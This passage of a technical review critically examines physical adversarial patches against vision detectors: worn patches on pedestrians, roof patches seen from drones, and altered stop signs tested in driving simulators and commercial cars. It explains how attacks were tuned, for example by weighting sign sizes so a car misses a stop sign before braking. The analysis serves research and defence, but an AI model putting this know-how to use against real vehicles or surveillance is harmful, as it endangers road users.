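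Greater distance alone would normally lower AP, so the rise probably reflects a weaker attack and may understate how much the attack weakened.

The evidence on angle is coarser. Zheng and colleagues ran the photographs through software designed to find and remove patches. With these defences, AP was 30% to 50% lower within 30° of the front than at other angles, which include side views where a flat patch is barely visible. Patches are therefore most effective from the front, but the comparison doesn't show whether they stop working at 40° or at 80°.

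The test has 540 frames, or 18 per patch. That is too few to cover every combination of distance and light from even two angles, so the separate trends for distance, angle and light may partly reflect which combinations the researchers chose.

### A claim of robustness at 1.5 metres

Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, tested a 24 × 24 cm patch on volunteers at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m and angles of −30°, 0° and 30°, with 20 trials at each of the nine positions. The attack was strongest at 1 to 1.5 m and from the front. They conclude that it is robust to changes in distance and tolerates common changes in angle.

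The range is very short for such a conclusion. Yan and colleagues call 1.5 m far range for surveillance, but most street cameras are much further from the people they film. The table gives the width of a 24 cm patch in an image from the geometry example's camera, which has a focal length of 1,000 pixels.

| Distance | Width in the frame | Width after the detector shrinks the frame to a third | Tests that include this distance |
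|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 480 px | 160 px | Yan and colleagues |
| 1 m | 240 px | 80 px | Yan and colleagues |
| 1.5 m | 160 px | 53 px | Yan and colleagues |
| 3 m | 80 px | 27 px | Zheng and colleagues; cut-outs |
| 6 m | 40 px | 13 px | Zheng and colleagues; cut-outs |
| 9 m | 27 px | 9 px | Zheng and colleagues; cut-outs |

The patch is six times as wide in the image at 1.5 m as at 9 m. In the other two tests, almost all the loss of effectiveness with distance occurred beyond the range that Yan and colleagues tried. They also tried only modest angles, since a flat patch turned by 30° appears only 13% narrower.

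With 20 trials, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 11 points, so differences of 20 points between positions could be due to chance. Yan and colleagues say that the detector found people accurately without a patch, but they don't report how often it failed at each position. Those failure rates matter at 0.5 m, where a frame 1,080 pixels high would show only 54 cm of the body. A detector may miss a person in such a frame even without a patch, so the attack's weaker result at 0.5 m is a little surprising. The attack may have done worse there because the patch looked much larger than it did during training.

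A loss of strength at very short range would also fit the trade-off between short and long range that Cheng and colleagues found. They developed a method to try to overcome this trade-off because earlier patterns commonly performed poorly at medium and long range, which agrees with the recovery that Zheng and colleagues measured. The method simulates distant patterns more realistically and balances the aims at different distances. They report that the resulting patterns work in physical tests against YOLOv5, Mask R-CNN (a relative of Faster R-CNN) and the transformer detector Deformable DETR.

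### High cameras and tilted patches

Most of these tests put the camera at about the height of the person, whereas street and building cameras often look down. If a camera is a height H above a patch on someone's chest and looks down at it at an angle θ, the patch is nearer when θ is large but also more foreshortened:

height in pixels = focal length in pixels × real height × sin θ × cos θ / H

As a person walks towards a raised camera, a patch on their chest appears tallest when the camera looks down at it at 45°. With a camera 6 m above the ground and a chest at 1.3 m, a 24 cm patch is about 20 pixels tall when the person is 10 m away along the ground, 25 at 5 m and 18 at 2 m. The patch keeps getting wider throughout the approach.

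In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed patterned clothing for such views. They warn that a small change in camera angle or pose can sharply reduce the success of a physical patch, and that less of the patch is visible from a high camera. In their physical tests, the clothing lowered the detector's mean confidence from 84.3% to 39.4%. Even with a mean below 50%, the detector may have found the person in most frames, because a few very low scores can pull the mean down.

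When people lean, bend or ride bicycles, a patch on the chest also rolls, meaning it rotates within the image. This roll could matter more than a moderate turn of the body, because the printed patch in *Breaking the Illusion* tolerated less roll than tilt, although nobody wore that patch.

In the same scene, widening the patch from 10% to 30% of the picture suppressed more detections, and moving the printed patch closer to an object strengthened its effect on that object. A worn patch moves with its wearer, but its position still matters because the cloth can slip and limbs can block the pattern.

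### Displays that change with the viewing side

Lu and colleagues had asked whether any pattern could fool a detector from most viewpoints. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020), Hoory, Shapira and colleagues instead used different patterns for different viewpoints. They attached flat screens to the rear and left side of a parked Hyundai Elantra and filmed it from 4 m away in an underground car park. As the camera moved around the car, they switched the screens by hand to patterns computed for the new view.

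A frame counted as a success if YOLOv2 reported no "car" in it. Three versions of the attack produced the patterns. One lowered the objectness score, one lowered the score for "car", and one lowered the product of the two.

| View | Screens and patterns | Objectness | Score for "car" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear | One screen, one pattern | 24.8% | 37.0% | 43.4% |
| Rear | Two screens, no switching | 28.5% | 62.4% | 74.0% |
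| Rear | Two screens, two sets of patterns | 40.0% | 81.0% | 67.6% |
| Rear | Two screens, three sets | 29.4% | 35.4% | 63.7% |
| Rear | Two screens, four sets | 25.1% | 17.4% | 51.9% |
| Left side | No switching | 0% | 9.5% | 90.0% |
| Left side | Two sets of patterns | 0% | 5.0% | 12.0% |
| Quarter circle | Best arrangement for each part | 40.0% | 41.3% | 80.0% |

The second screen helped in every version. With only the rear screen, the attack almost always failed once the sides of the car came into view. Switching patterns helped much less consistently. At the rear it raised the best result from 74% to 81%, but at the side it made the only version that had worked fail.

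The need for several screens shows that a single flat pattern in one place cannot hide a car from every side, mainly because the camera often cannot see the pattern properly. Zhu (2024) notes in *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* that two earlier infrared attacks on model cars also worked only within limited angles, for example up to 30° to either side with the camera level. Covering the whole vehicle in camouflage is another way to address this problem.

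It is less clear that one place needs several patterns. The best specialised patterns should do at least as well as one general pattern, so a drop from 90% to 12% has to come from the computation or the filming. One likely cause is the small training set of 471 video frames, which Hoory and colleagues had to divide among the views. The failure of a specialised pattern in this experiment is weak evidence of what the best single pattern could do.

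Even a successful display depends on knowing where the camera is. A pattern chosen for one camera may fail against another that views the car from a different side. The 80% success rate over a quarter circle therefore doesn't mean that the car was hidden from every angle in that range at once. A printed pattern can't switch, so a single pattern would have to work across the whole range.

Hoory and colleagues do not report how often YOLOv2 missed the car with blank screens attached, so it is unknown how much the patterns increased the miss rate. The rear screen covered about 15% of the back of the car. In a digital test over a 120° range of camera angles, one pattern on this screen succeeded in over 90% of frames, more than twice the best rate for a single screen in the filmed tests. The camera may have followed different routes in the digital and filmed tests, but attacks using posters and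 shirts also succeeded more often in digital tests than in filmed ones.

Outdoors in noon sunlight, the attack's best success rate over the quarter circle fell from 80% to 23%, which the researchers attribute to brightness and reflections on the screens. Paper reflects light differently, so this result doesn't apply directly to printed patterns, although Zheng and colleagues also found that attacks were weaker in brighter light.

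### Cars mistaken for trucks, and other car models

In some of the successful frames, YOLOv2 reported a bus or a truck. These frames counted as successes because no "car" label appeared, but the error would make little difference to a vehicle that brakes for buses and trucks too. Hoory and colleagues therefore computed new patterns that also lowered the scores for "bus" and "truck", and counted a frame as a success only if none of the three labels appeared. The best success rate was 72%, and YOLOv2's outputs included "cake", "boat", "person" and "traffic light".

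The 8-point drop from the original 80% suggests that the attack can avoid similar labels with a modest loss of success. It doesn't measure the share of buses and trucks among the earlier successes, because the patterns were different. The rule for counting successes also affects comparisons between types of object. COCO has several classes close to "car" but none close to "person", so a rule that accepts any wrong label gives an attack on a car more easy ways to succeed.

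All the patterns so far came from videos of one car. Hoory and colleagues put the same screens and patterns on two other cars and repeated the quarter-circle test.

| Car | Role | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Elantra | Used to compute the patterns | 80% |
| Fiat Tipo | New | 71% |
| Toyota Corolla | New | 51% |

Hoory and colleagues attribute the difference to appearance, since the Fiat resembled the Hyundai in shape and colour while the Toyota had a different colour. This explanation is a guess, because they tested only two new cars. YOLOv2 may also detect one car model more easily than another without any pattern, and a blank-screen test on each car would have shown whether it does. Training on several car models would probably improve transfer, as they expect, but they did not test this.

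Changing the detector mattered far more than changing the car. On the original Hyundai, the patterns did not work on Fast R-CNN or Mask R-CNN, and succeeded on YOLOv3 in at most 13.8% of frames, averaged across views. They worked very well on YOLOv3 from behind the car but poorly from the side.

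## Vehicles seen from the air

From a drone or a satellite, a car may be only a few pixels wide. In xView, a collection of satellite images, each pixel covers 30 cm of ground. A car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide is therefore about 15 by 6 pixels, and a 1.2 m wide patch on its roof is 4 pixels wide. Cars seen from above can also point in any direction, so a roof patch can appear at any roll angle. As a drone descends, the car and its patch grow together in the image, and both look six times as wide from 20 m as from 120 m.

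Published results range from complete failure to large reductions in a detector's scores.

### One Jeep in the Mojave desert

In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues tested printed patches on a Jeep Wrangler driving around a desert property in California. A drone followed the Jeep and recorded 22 videos, mostly from 400 feet (122 m), though it sometimes climbed or descended.

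They attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN. One had been trained only on COCO's everyday photographs. The other three had each been trained further on either xView, aerial photographs of cars at 15 cm per pixel (COWC), or drone pictures of a Humvee in the California desert (OATML).

Lee and Kolter's attack, which raises the detector's overall error, produced two patches for each model, one of 160 × 160 pixels and one of 320 × 320. The attack can include expectation over transformation (EOT), but only one of the eight patches, the smaller xView patch, used it, with the patch's size varied by a factor of 0.5 to 2.

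The table gives the digital results as mAP followed by average recall. It omits the COCO-only model, which scored almost zero even without a patch.

| Patch | xView model | COWC model | OATML model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.71 / 0.77 |
| Random, 160 px | 0.04 / 0.11 | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| Computed, 160 px | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.19 / 0.49 | 0.14 / 0.74 |
| Random, 320 px | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
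| Computed, 320 px | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.73 |

The computed patches degraded detection far more than random ones, but not always by hiding vehicles. On the OATML model, the larger patch cut mAP from 0.71 to 0.02 but barely changed recall. The model still drew a box on the Humvee in most images, along with many false boxes. The same attack had also produced mostly false boxes when Labarbarie and colleagues placed the patch in the corner of a photograph.

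For the physical test, Hartnett and colleagues printed patches on sheets 4 feet (1.2 m) square and on smaller paper and fabric, then fixed them to the Jeep or laid them along its route. They found no frame in which a patch hid the Jeep or made the detector draw a false box on the patch, and they call the physical attacks "entirely ineffective".

A patch pasted digitally into a desert frame still worked, so the scenery alone doesn't explain why the printed patches failed. Close-up phone photographs of the prints also triggered many false detections, so printing had not destroyed the pattern. However, in a phone photograph of the Jeep with several patches attached, the detector drew no false boxes on the patches. The researchers thought size and lighting might be the reason.

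The researchers acknowledge that they tried one kind of attack, did not vary the conditions systematically and judged some results by eye. None of the detectors suited the site well, and the xView model classified the Jeep as a truck in some frames and as a building in one close view. The team considered this mismatch realistic, since many users would also rely on lightly adapted models. The patches also failed in the lower-altitude footage, including a close view of the Jeep, but the researchers don't say how many frames they checked at each height.

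### Patches trained at the wrong size

At xView's resolution, a patch 160 pixels wide represents a square 48 m wide, whereas the printed patch was 1.2 m wide. The mismatch was also large in pixels, which are what the detector responds to. With the geometry example's camera, which has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the printed patch would be about 10 pixels wide from 400 feet. In training, the one patch that used EOT never appeared smaller than 80 pixels. Its failure is weak evidence against EOT because the test was far outside the sampled range.

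Hartnett and colleagues also suspected that scale contributed to the attack's failure. In a digital example, shrinking either the patch or the surrounding image to 89.5% of its original size stopped the attack from working. A patch this sensitive to scale would probably fail on almost any flight, regardless of printing or lighting.

### Printed patches at 40 and 60 metres

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, had more success with a roof patch of 1.19 × 0.84 m, slightly smaller than the one on the Jeep. They filmed a street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 m up, and a car park from a drone at 60 m. They had computed the patches to lower YOLOv3's objectness score directly, using photographs of the same two places and scaling each patch to roughly its real size. They also tried three printed strips on the ground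 around a car.

Their measure is the mean objectness score with the patch divided by the mean score without it, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack.

| Patch and conditions | Grey car | White car | Blue car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, 40 m, moving | 0.343 | 0.286 | – |
| Roof, 40 m, parked in sun | 0.251 | 0.285 | – |
| Roof, 40 m, parked in shade | 0.255 | 0.197 | – |
| Ground strips, 40 m, parked in sun | 0.429 | 0.748 | – |
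| Roof, 60 m, parked in sun | 0.509 | 0.746 | – |
| Roof, 60 m, parked in shade | – | – | 0.208 |

These ratios are the fraction of a car's score that remains with the patch, not miss rates. A car that scores 0.9 without a patch would average about 0.23 at a ratio of 0.25, well below a threshold of 0.5. At a ratio of 0.746, it would average 0.67, and the detector would usually still report it.

Du and colleagues did not film a plain or random patch, but they did paste random patches into photographs. On car roofs, these random patches lowered the objectness score by 29% in the street and 51% in the car park. The printed adversarial patches on roofs lowered it by 66% to 80% in the street, which is good evidence that their pattern worked there. In the car park, they lowered it by only 49% for the grey car and 25% for the white one, no more than the random patches did digitally. The blue car's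 score dropped by 79%, but it started lower than the others'.

Both cars filmed in the sun at both sites were harder to hide at 60 m than at 40 m. This fits the prediction from geometry, but the camera, the site and the patch changed along with the altitude.

The table of physical results in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) repeats figures from Du and colleagues, whom the paper credits, so it is not a second confirmation. The paper's new evidence is digital and comes from the street scene, where YOLOv3 had an mAP of 56.2% without a patch.

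| Patch | Random pattern | Computed pattern | Computed, with simulated weather in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 20.0% | 6.0% | 4.1% |
| Three strips around the car | 27.3% | 7.5% | 4.9% |
| Two strips beside the car | 39.7% | 10.9% | 5.5% |

Woo and Lee conclude that the three strips work best digitally and that training with simulated weather doesn't help. They base both conclusions on the average reduction in objectness. Measured by mAP, the roof patch did slightly better than the strips, and weather training strengthened all three attacks.

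They also offer a plausible reason why roof patches did better in the physical tests. A roof patch moves with the car, whereas a small parking error changes how strips on the ground line up with it. Ground patterns may still work under other conditions. In *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) report strong physical attacks that use patterns placed around the target without covering it and transfer well between aerial detectors.

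The object's type has received less attention. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* had found that a patch for one class can work on others, and *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) found in digital tests that a single pattern could hide different types of aeroplane. Noise patches of similar size had much less effect, so the result wasn't only due to covering the planes. The paper left tests with real patches to future work.

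### Success on drone photographs

In *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (2023), Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas pasted patches onto cars, trucks, buses and people in VisDrone, a collection of over 10,000 photographs taken from drones. They counted how many objects YOLOv5 no longer found, and reported success rates of up to 80%. The patch for cars succeeded 78% of the time against the small version of YOLOv5 and 69% to 79% of the time against two large versions.

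Covering the objects caused part of this effect. Averaged over the four classes, the small model's mAP was 0.66 without a patch, 0.40 with a random patch and 0.11 with a computed one, so a random patch alone caused nearly half of the drop. The success rate against cars rose from 41% to 78% when the patch grew from 20% to 30% of the box.

The researchers say the method accounts for a drone's changing perspective, angle, distance and brightness. In training, they varied the patch's colours, contrast and brightness and rotated it by up to 20° either way. The patch always filled 30% of the object's box, so distance varied only through the sizes of the objects in the photographs. They removed objects that covered less than 0.05% of the image, or about 14 × 14 pixels in a 640 × 640 frame. They don't report success by object size, so the remaining cars could have been much easier to hide when large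 than when small.

The rotation range, 20° either way, is also narrow for an overhead view, and Du and colleagues used the same range. A roof patch can point in any direction as the car turns, and classifier tests by Lennon and colleagues showed that a patch can fail badly outside its training angles. The range may be enough for a street where most cars point along the road, but it doesn't show that one patch works at every heading.

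### Success by altitude

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026), by a different team, breaks down its results by altitude, which the other studies do not. The team put a 2 m × 2 m decal on vehicles in a simulated city. The table shows how often the decal made SegFormer-B0 miss a vehicle that the model had located without it, with the camera looking almost straight down. The widths follow from the simulated camera's focal length of 711 pixels.

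| Altitude | Width of the decal in the image | Views | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 to 30 m | 75 to 47 px | 68 | 69.1% |
| 30 to 40 m | 47 to 36 px | 55 | 18.2% |
| 40 to 50 m | 36 to 28 px | 60 | 6.7% |
| 50 to 63 m | 28 to 23 px | 55 | 3.6% |

Reducing the decal's width by a little more than half removed nearly all of its effect. The test used only three vehicles, and their results differed most at low altitude, so the exact rates are uncertain.

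During training, the researchers also removed detail that the camera couldn't resolve. They calculated how many cells of the pattern fall within one image pixel in each direction:

cells per pixel = cells across the patch × ground width of one pixel / width of the patch

With 256 cells across 2 m, about 7 cells fit across a pixel that covers 5.6 cm of ground, which is the pixel size at an altitude of about 40 m for the camera used. The success rate was still only 6.7% at 40 to 50 m, so removing unusable detail was not enough to make the decal work there.

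Success also dropped as the camera moved away from directly overhead, from 28.9% within 10° of vertical to 7.4% between 30° and 40° and zero beyond 60°. At a fixed altitude, a more slanted view is also more distant, so a flat roof patch covers less of the image. Its area there shrinks with the cube of the cosine of the angle from vertical, to about 55% of its overhead value at 35°. Success fell more over the same range, by about three quarters, probably in part because training used only views within 8° of vertical.

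SegFormer-B0 is a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Against the four detectors in the study, the decal worked little better than an ordinary printed design of the same size. RetinaNet, which the researchers attacked directly, lost 5.1% of vehicles with the decal and 3.4% with the ordinary design, and the two rates stayed close at every altitude. The steep decline therefore doesn't show how a successful attack on a detector weakens with altitude.

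Even for SegFormer-B0, the decal's measured advantage depends on the control. Over all views, the decal succeeded 12.7% of the time, the ordinary design 0.1% and a plain grey square 8.2%. The decal's success rate was therefore less than 5 percentage points higher than the grey square's.

In the same study, the decal used one pattern for every view and succeeded in 42% of the 24 views from nearly overhead. A separate pattern computed for each view, with the same limits on colour and detail, succeeded in all 24. The second result is an upper bound, because the researchers tested each pattern on the image used to compute it and did not simulate printing.

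Finally, Shrestha and colleagues printed the decal for two die-cast model vehicles and photographed these from distances scaled to match the simulated altitudes. The attack failed in all 21 photographs within the simulated range, as RetinaNet found the vehicle each time. They calculate an upper limit of 13.3% on the attack's true success rate. This treats the photographs as independent, although they came from only seven camera poses. Counting each pose once would raise the limit to about 35%. The result is also weak evidence about the effect of printing, because the decal had barely affected RetinaNet in simulation.

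### What explains the disagreement

The most informative comparison is between the two full-sized printed tests.

| | Hartnett and colleagues | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Roof patch | 1.22 × 1.22 m | 1.19 × 0.84 m |
| Camera height | Mostly 122 m | 40 or 60 m |
| Patch width with the 1,000-pixel camera | 10 px | About 30 or 20 px |
| Patch size in training | 160 or 320 px, fixed for all but one patch | Scaled to its real size in the scene |
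| Training photographs | Other places | The same places |
| What the attack changed | Overall detection error | Objectness score |
| Detector | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 |

The attack most likely failed in the desert mainly because the patch's size in use differed from its size in training. The digital attack failed after a 10% change in size, and the size changed far more during the flight. Altitude probably made the attack even weaker by leaving few pixels for any pattern, though the attack also failed when Hartnett and colleagues filmed from lower down.

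Printing is a weaker explanation for the failure in the desert test, because those prints still misled the detector in close-up photographs and Du and colleagues' prints worked from 40 m. Sheet size can't explain the difference between the two tests, since the patch that failed was the larger one. Digital tests such as the one on VisDrone look more successful partly because the software keeps each patch close to the sizes and angles used to train it.

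The detector and the attack's objective remain possible causes, because both differed between the two printed tests. Separating their effects from that of altitude would require filming the same car from about 20 to 120 m at several headings, first with a computed patch and then with a blank sheet of the same size, and running both detectors on the footage.

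## Driving systems that see the same object many times

A car's camera captures a stop sign in dozens of frames as the car approaches, and the system only has to recognise the sign in time to brake. Most tests so far have measured whether an attack fools the detector in single frames, or the share of frames in a drive in which it does. An adversarial pattern can score well on either measure without ever making a car run a stop sign, because the detector may still recognise the sign in a few frames and the rest of the system can keep using those detections in later frames.

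### One approach to a sign

The camera and the 0.75 m sign are the same as in the geometry example. The sign faces the traffic and stands 4 m to the right of the camera's path. The car drives at 25 mph (11.2 m/s), and the camera films 30 frames per second.

| Distance along the road | Sign width | Direction of the sign from the camera | Sign's distance from the image centre | Frames until the next row |
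|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 19 px | 6° | 100 px | 54 |
| 20 m | 38 px | 11° | 200 px | 27 |
| 10 m | 75 px | 22° | 400 px | 13 |
| 5 m | 150 px | 39° | 800 px | – |

Size, viewing angle and position in the frame all change together, so a drive alone cannot show which of them made a pattern fail.

Suppose an attack makes the detector miss a sign with probability 0.9 in each frame, independently of the other frames. At 30 frames per second, the probability that the detector misses the sign in every frame for one second is 0.9^30, or about 4%. It therefore has about a 96% chance of detecting the sign at least once.

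Real misses are correlated, because successive frames show nearly the same view in the same light. If all the frames in each block of ten shared the same outcome, the detector would have only three independent chances to see the sign, and would miss it throughout with probability 0.9^3, or 73%. Misses can also depend on distance. A pattern that always hides the sign in the 27 farthest frames and never in the three nearest has the same 90% average, but it can't hide the sign for the whole second. The probability of missing the sign for the whole second could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 90% with the same average, and the 4% is only an illustration.

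Some recent papers on vision-language driving models score attacks over a vehicle's whole approach to an object. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), patches changed the output as intended in 78.5% to 89.1% of frames on the model they were made to attack, and in 64.7% to 79.4% when transferred to another model. These percentages don't show whether the frames where the attack failed were scattered or consecutive. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) also measures the longest unbroken run of frames in which the attack succeeded, since software might filter out scattered errors. But it samples only one frame every half second, so the model could have given correct outputs between the sampled frames of an apparently unbroken run.

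### What a tracker keeps

A tracker links detections of the same object from frame to frame and predicts where the object will appear next. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the two thresholds that control it. The tracker starts a track once the detector has found an object in H consecutive frames, and deletes the track after R consecutive frames without a match. The paper uses settings from earlier work, which give H = 6 and R = 60 at 30 frames per second.

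To erase a sign that the system is already tracking, a pattern therefore has to hide it for 60 frames in a row, during which a car at 25 mph travels 22 m. Jia and colleagues conclude that this requires a success rate of more than 98% per frame. If frames were independent, a 98% rate would give only a 30% chance of hiding the sign throughout a given run of 60 frames.

For a sign without a track, the same thresholds help the attacker. If the detector misses the sign in 90% of frames, independently, the chance of six consecutive detections within 30 frames is less than 1 in 40,000, so the 96% chance of at least one detection would be almost no help. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the detector finds the sign reliably before the pattern begins to work.

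The 98% figure applies only to attacks that erase detections. Jia and colleagues also attacked the tracker by replacing an object's box with a slightly shifted one, so that the tracker predicted the wrong path. On 20 driving clips, this took two or three frames on average. However, they computed the changes separately for individual frames, and a printed pattern cannot change from one frame to the next.

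### Published attacks in a complete simulated car

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether three published attacks could make a car run a stop sign. The attacks were RP2 (Eykholt and colleagues), SIB (Zhao and colleagues) and FTE (Wei Jia and colleagues, 2022). They recomputed RP2 and FTE, and printed the SIB signs from images that Zhao and colleagues had shared.

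They filmed the full-size printed signs from the road with a phone, from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured each detector's success in nine distance ranges. They then randomly deleted the car's detections of the sign in the SVL driving simulator, at rates based on these measurements. The simulated car also had a tracker, a route planner and speed control, so a missed detection affected its driving only if these components did not compensate for it. They made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph, and counted a run as a violation if the car crossed the stop line.

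No attack caused a violation at speeds where the car obeyed the unaltered sign. The table compares this result with the detectors' average miss rates, which weight each distance range equally. The averages for signs without an attack pattern are calculated from the published rates for each range.

| Attack and detector | Missed with the pattern | Missed without it | Attack gain | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
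| RP2, YOLOv2 | 71% | 66% | 5 points | 0% |
| SIB, YOLOv3 | 53% | 44% | 9 points | 0% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53% | 44% | 9 points | 0% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41% | 26% | 15 points | 0% |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 5% | 0% | 5 points | 0% |

YOLOv2 never detected even the unaltered sign beyond 20 m, where five of the nine ranges lie, so the 71% for RP2 overstates the attack's effect. The gap between frame-level success and driving failures is therefore partly due to missing baselines for unaltered signs.

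The rest comes from the distances at which the patterns worked. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 m to brake. When the SIB sign was 15 to 20 m away, YOLOv3 still detected it in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker was already following it before the car had to brake.

The 0% violation rate is uncertain because ten runs without a violation are compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. The simulation also deletes detections independently, which makes long gaps rarer than in real video with the same average detection rate, so it may understate how often a tracker loses the sign.

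The result also depends on the car's settings. With FTE on YOLOv5 at 35 mph, gentler braking (3.4 m/s² instead of 6.0) led to violations in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. The car needs about 36 m to stop at that rate, and YOLOv5 detected the unaltered sign in only a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 m. Wang, Luo and colleagues give no violation rate for an unaltered sign under these settings, so the pattern may not have caused all of the violations.

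### The sizes that matter before braking

Wang, Luo and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the sign sizes used in computing the patterns. Earlier attackers had used expectation over transformation (EOT) with sign widths spread evenly over a range of pixels. A car at constant speed sees small signs for much longer than large ones. For a sign of real width L that appears s pixels wide to a camera with focal length f,

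frames per pixel of sign width = frame rate × f × L / (speed × s²)

Doubling the sign's width in the image therefore cuts this number to a quarter. In the example above, the car films 54 frames while the sign grows by 19 pixels, from 19 to 38, but only 27 frames while it grows by another 37 pixels.

Many of these frames don't affect whether the car stops. Once the car is within its braking distance of the sign, detecting it is too late for the car to stop in time, and at very long range the detector misses the sign anyway. The outcome depends on the frames in between, and the range they cover depends on speed. A car braking at 6 m/s² needs about 10 m to stop from 25 mph and 20 m from 35 mph.

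Wang, Luo and colleagues recomputed the patterns for the sizes in this range, weighting each size by how often a car would see it. The table shows the new violation rates. With the original patterns, the rate was 0% in every case shown. They left out speeds at which the car also ran the unaltered sign.

| Attack and detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 100% | – | – |
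| FTE, YOLOv3 | 40% | 100% | – |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The 10% also required making the pattern smoother. Without that change, the new FTE pattern hid the sign from YOLOv5 in 93% of frames at 20 to 25 m but only 4% at 10 to 15 m. The same printed sign can therefore be dangerous for a car at 35 mph, which has to start braking before it reaches the closer range, but nearly harmless for a car at 25 mph, which can still use a detection made there.

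Restricting the range of sizes raised the violation rate by about 28 points on average, and weighting the sizes realistically raised it by 20. Doing both raised it by about 70. A separate simulation with RP2 again showed the trade-off between breadth and peak strength. A pattern computed for signs 30 to 100 pixels wide hid the sign in 68% of frames between 10 and 15 m, while one computed for signs 30 to 416 pixels wide never hid it at that distance.

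By contrast, an existing T-shirt attack made the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average even before the researchers adapted it, and in 82% afterwards. This is only weak evidence that people are easier to hide than signs, because the researchers tested the shirts digitally but used printed signs. They also give no collision rate for a plain shirt.

### Commercial cars that remember a sign

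The same lead researcher then tested cars on sale in the United States. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues name five models and report results for four, but don't say which four in order to protect the manufacturers. They used RP2, SIB and FTE patterns computed on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, drove at 5 mph, and counted an attack as successful if the car did not correctly display the sign.

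Hiding worked in 2 of 30 combinations (6.7%), both involving the stop-sign function of one car. Each combination had only three runs, so one that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to 63%. The low speed probably also made hiding harder, because a camera records five times as many frames per metre at 5 mph as at 25 mph.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving. The two results are compatible, since an attack can work reliably on one product and fail on most others. The earlier attack was also designed to make the system misread signs rather than miss them.

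One possible reason for the low success rate is that the cars keep signs in memory. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed the cars a sign for 1 to 3 seconds, then hid it. Three of the four cars still had it in memory 60 seconds later, whereas a tracker with R = 60 would have dropped it after two seconds. The researchers infer that the systems store a sign's type and location until the car has finished responding to it.

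To estimate the effect of this memory, they divide the approach into stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If fᵢ is the share of attempts in which an attack succeeds in stretch i, then

success in hiding a sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

success in showing a false sign = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)

A hiding attack has to succeed in every stretch, while a false sign has to succeed in only one. If an attack always fails in the first of two stretches and always succeeds in the second, its average success rate is 50%, but its overall success rate is 0% for hiding an object and 100% for showing a false sign. Like the 30-frame example, multiplying rates across stretches assumes that the stretches are independent.

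| Calculated success | Attacker knows the detector | After transfer to another detector |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a sign | about 7% | about 13% |
| Showing a false sign | 87.6% | 64.2% |

These figures come from applying the formulas to tests on research detectors. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so there is no measured success rate for false signs on these products. The ordinary average for hiding attacks made with knowledge of the detector was about 56%. It is odd that hiding attacks score higher after transfer, but the two averages presumably cover different sets of attacks.

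The formulas also change which improvements to an attack look worthwhile. Some design changes raised the average frame-level rate by more than 20 percentage points but raised the calculated system-level rate by only 1 percentage point.

### Patterns that move with the car

In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) ran complete drives in the CARLA simulator, where the car's own braking and steering determine what its camera records next. They used a fabrication attack, in which pedestrians wore shirts printed with a computed pattern meant to make the car stop for a sign that wasn't there. The pattern was disguised as a red camellia. The driving agent, Simlingo, uses a language model to interpret the scene. It was the only one of the 27 available agents that responded to stop signs as the test required.

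The table shows the number of runs out of ten in which the car stopped completely and the agent reported a stop sign as the reason. Two pedestrians each wore half of the image, and walking pedestrians kept pace with the car.

| On the shirts | One, standing | One, walking | Two, standing | Two, walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Plain flower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Computed pattern | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

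Movement made a difference. By Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small counts, a gap as large as 5 stops against 0 would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The same is true of the gap between one and two walking pedestrians. The evidence that the pattern worked better than the plain flower in the car is much weaker, since a gap as large as 5 against 3 would arise by chance about 65% of the time. The pattern had a much clearer advantage on YOLOv5, the detector used to compute it, where it succeeded in 32.6% of tests and the plain flower in 0.7%.

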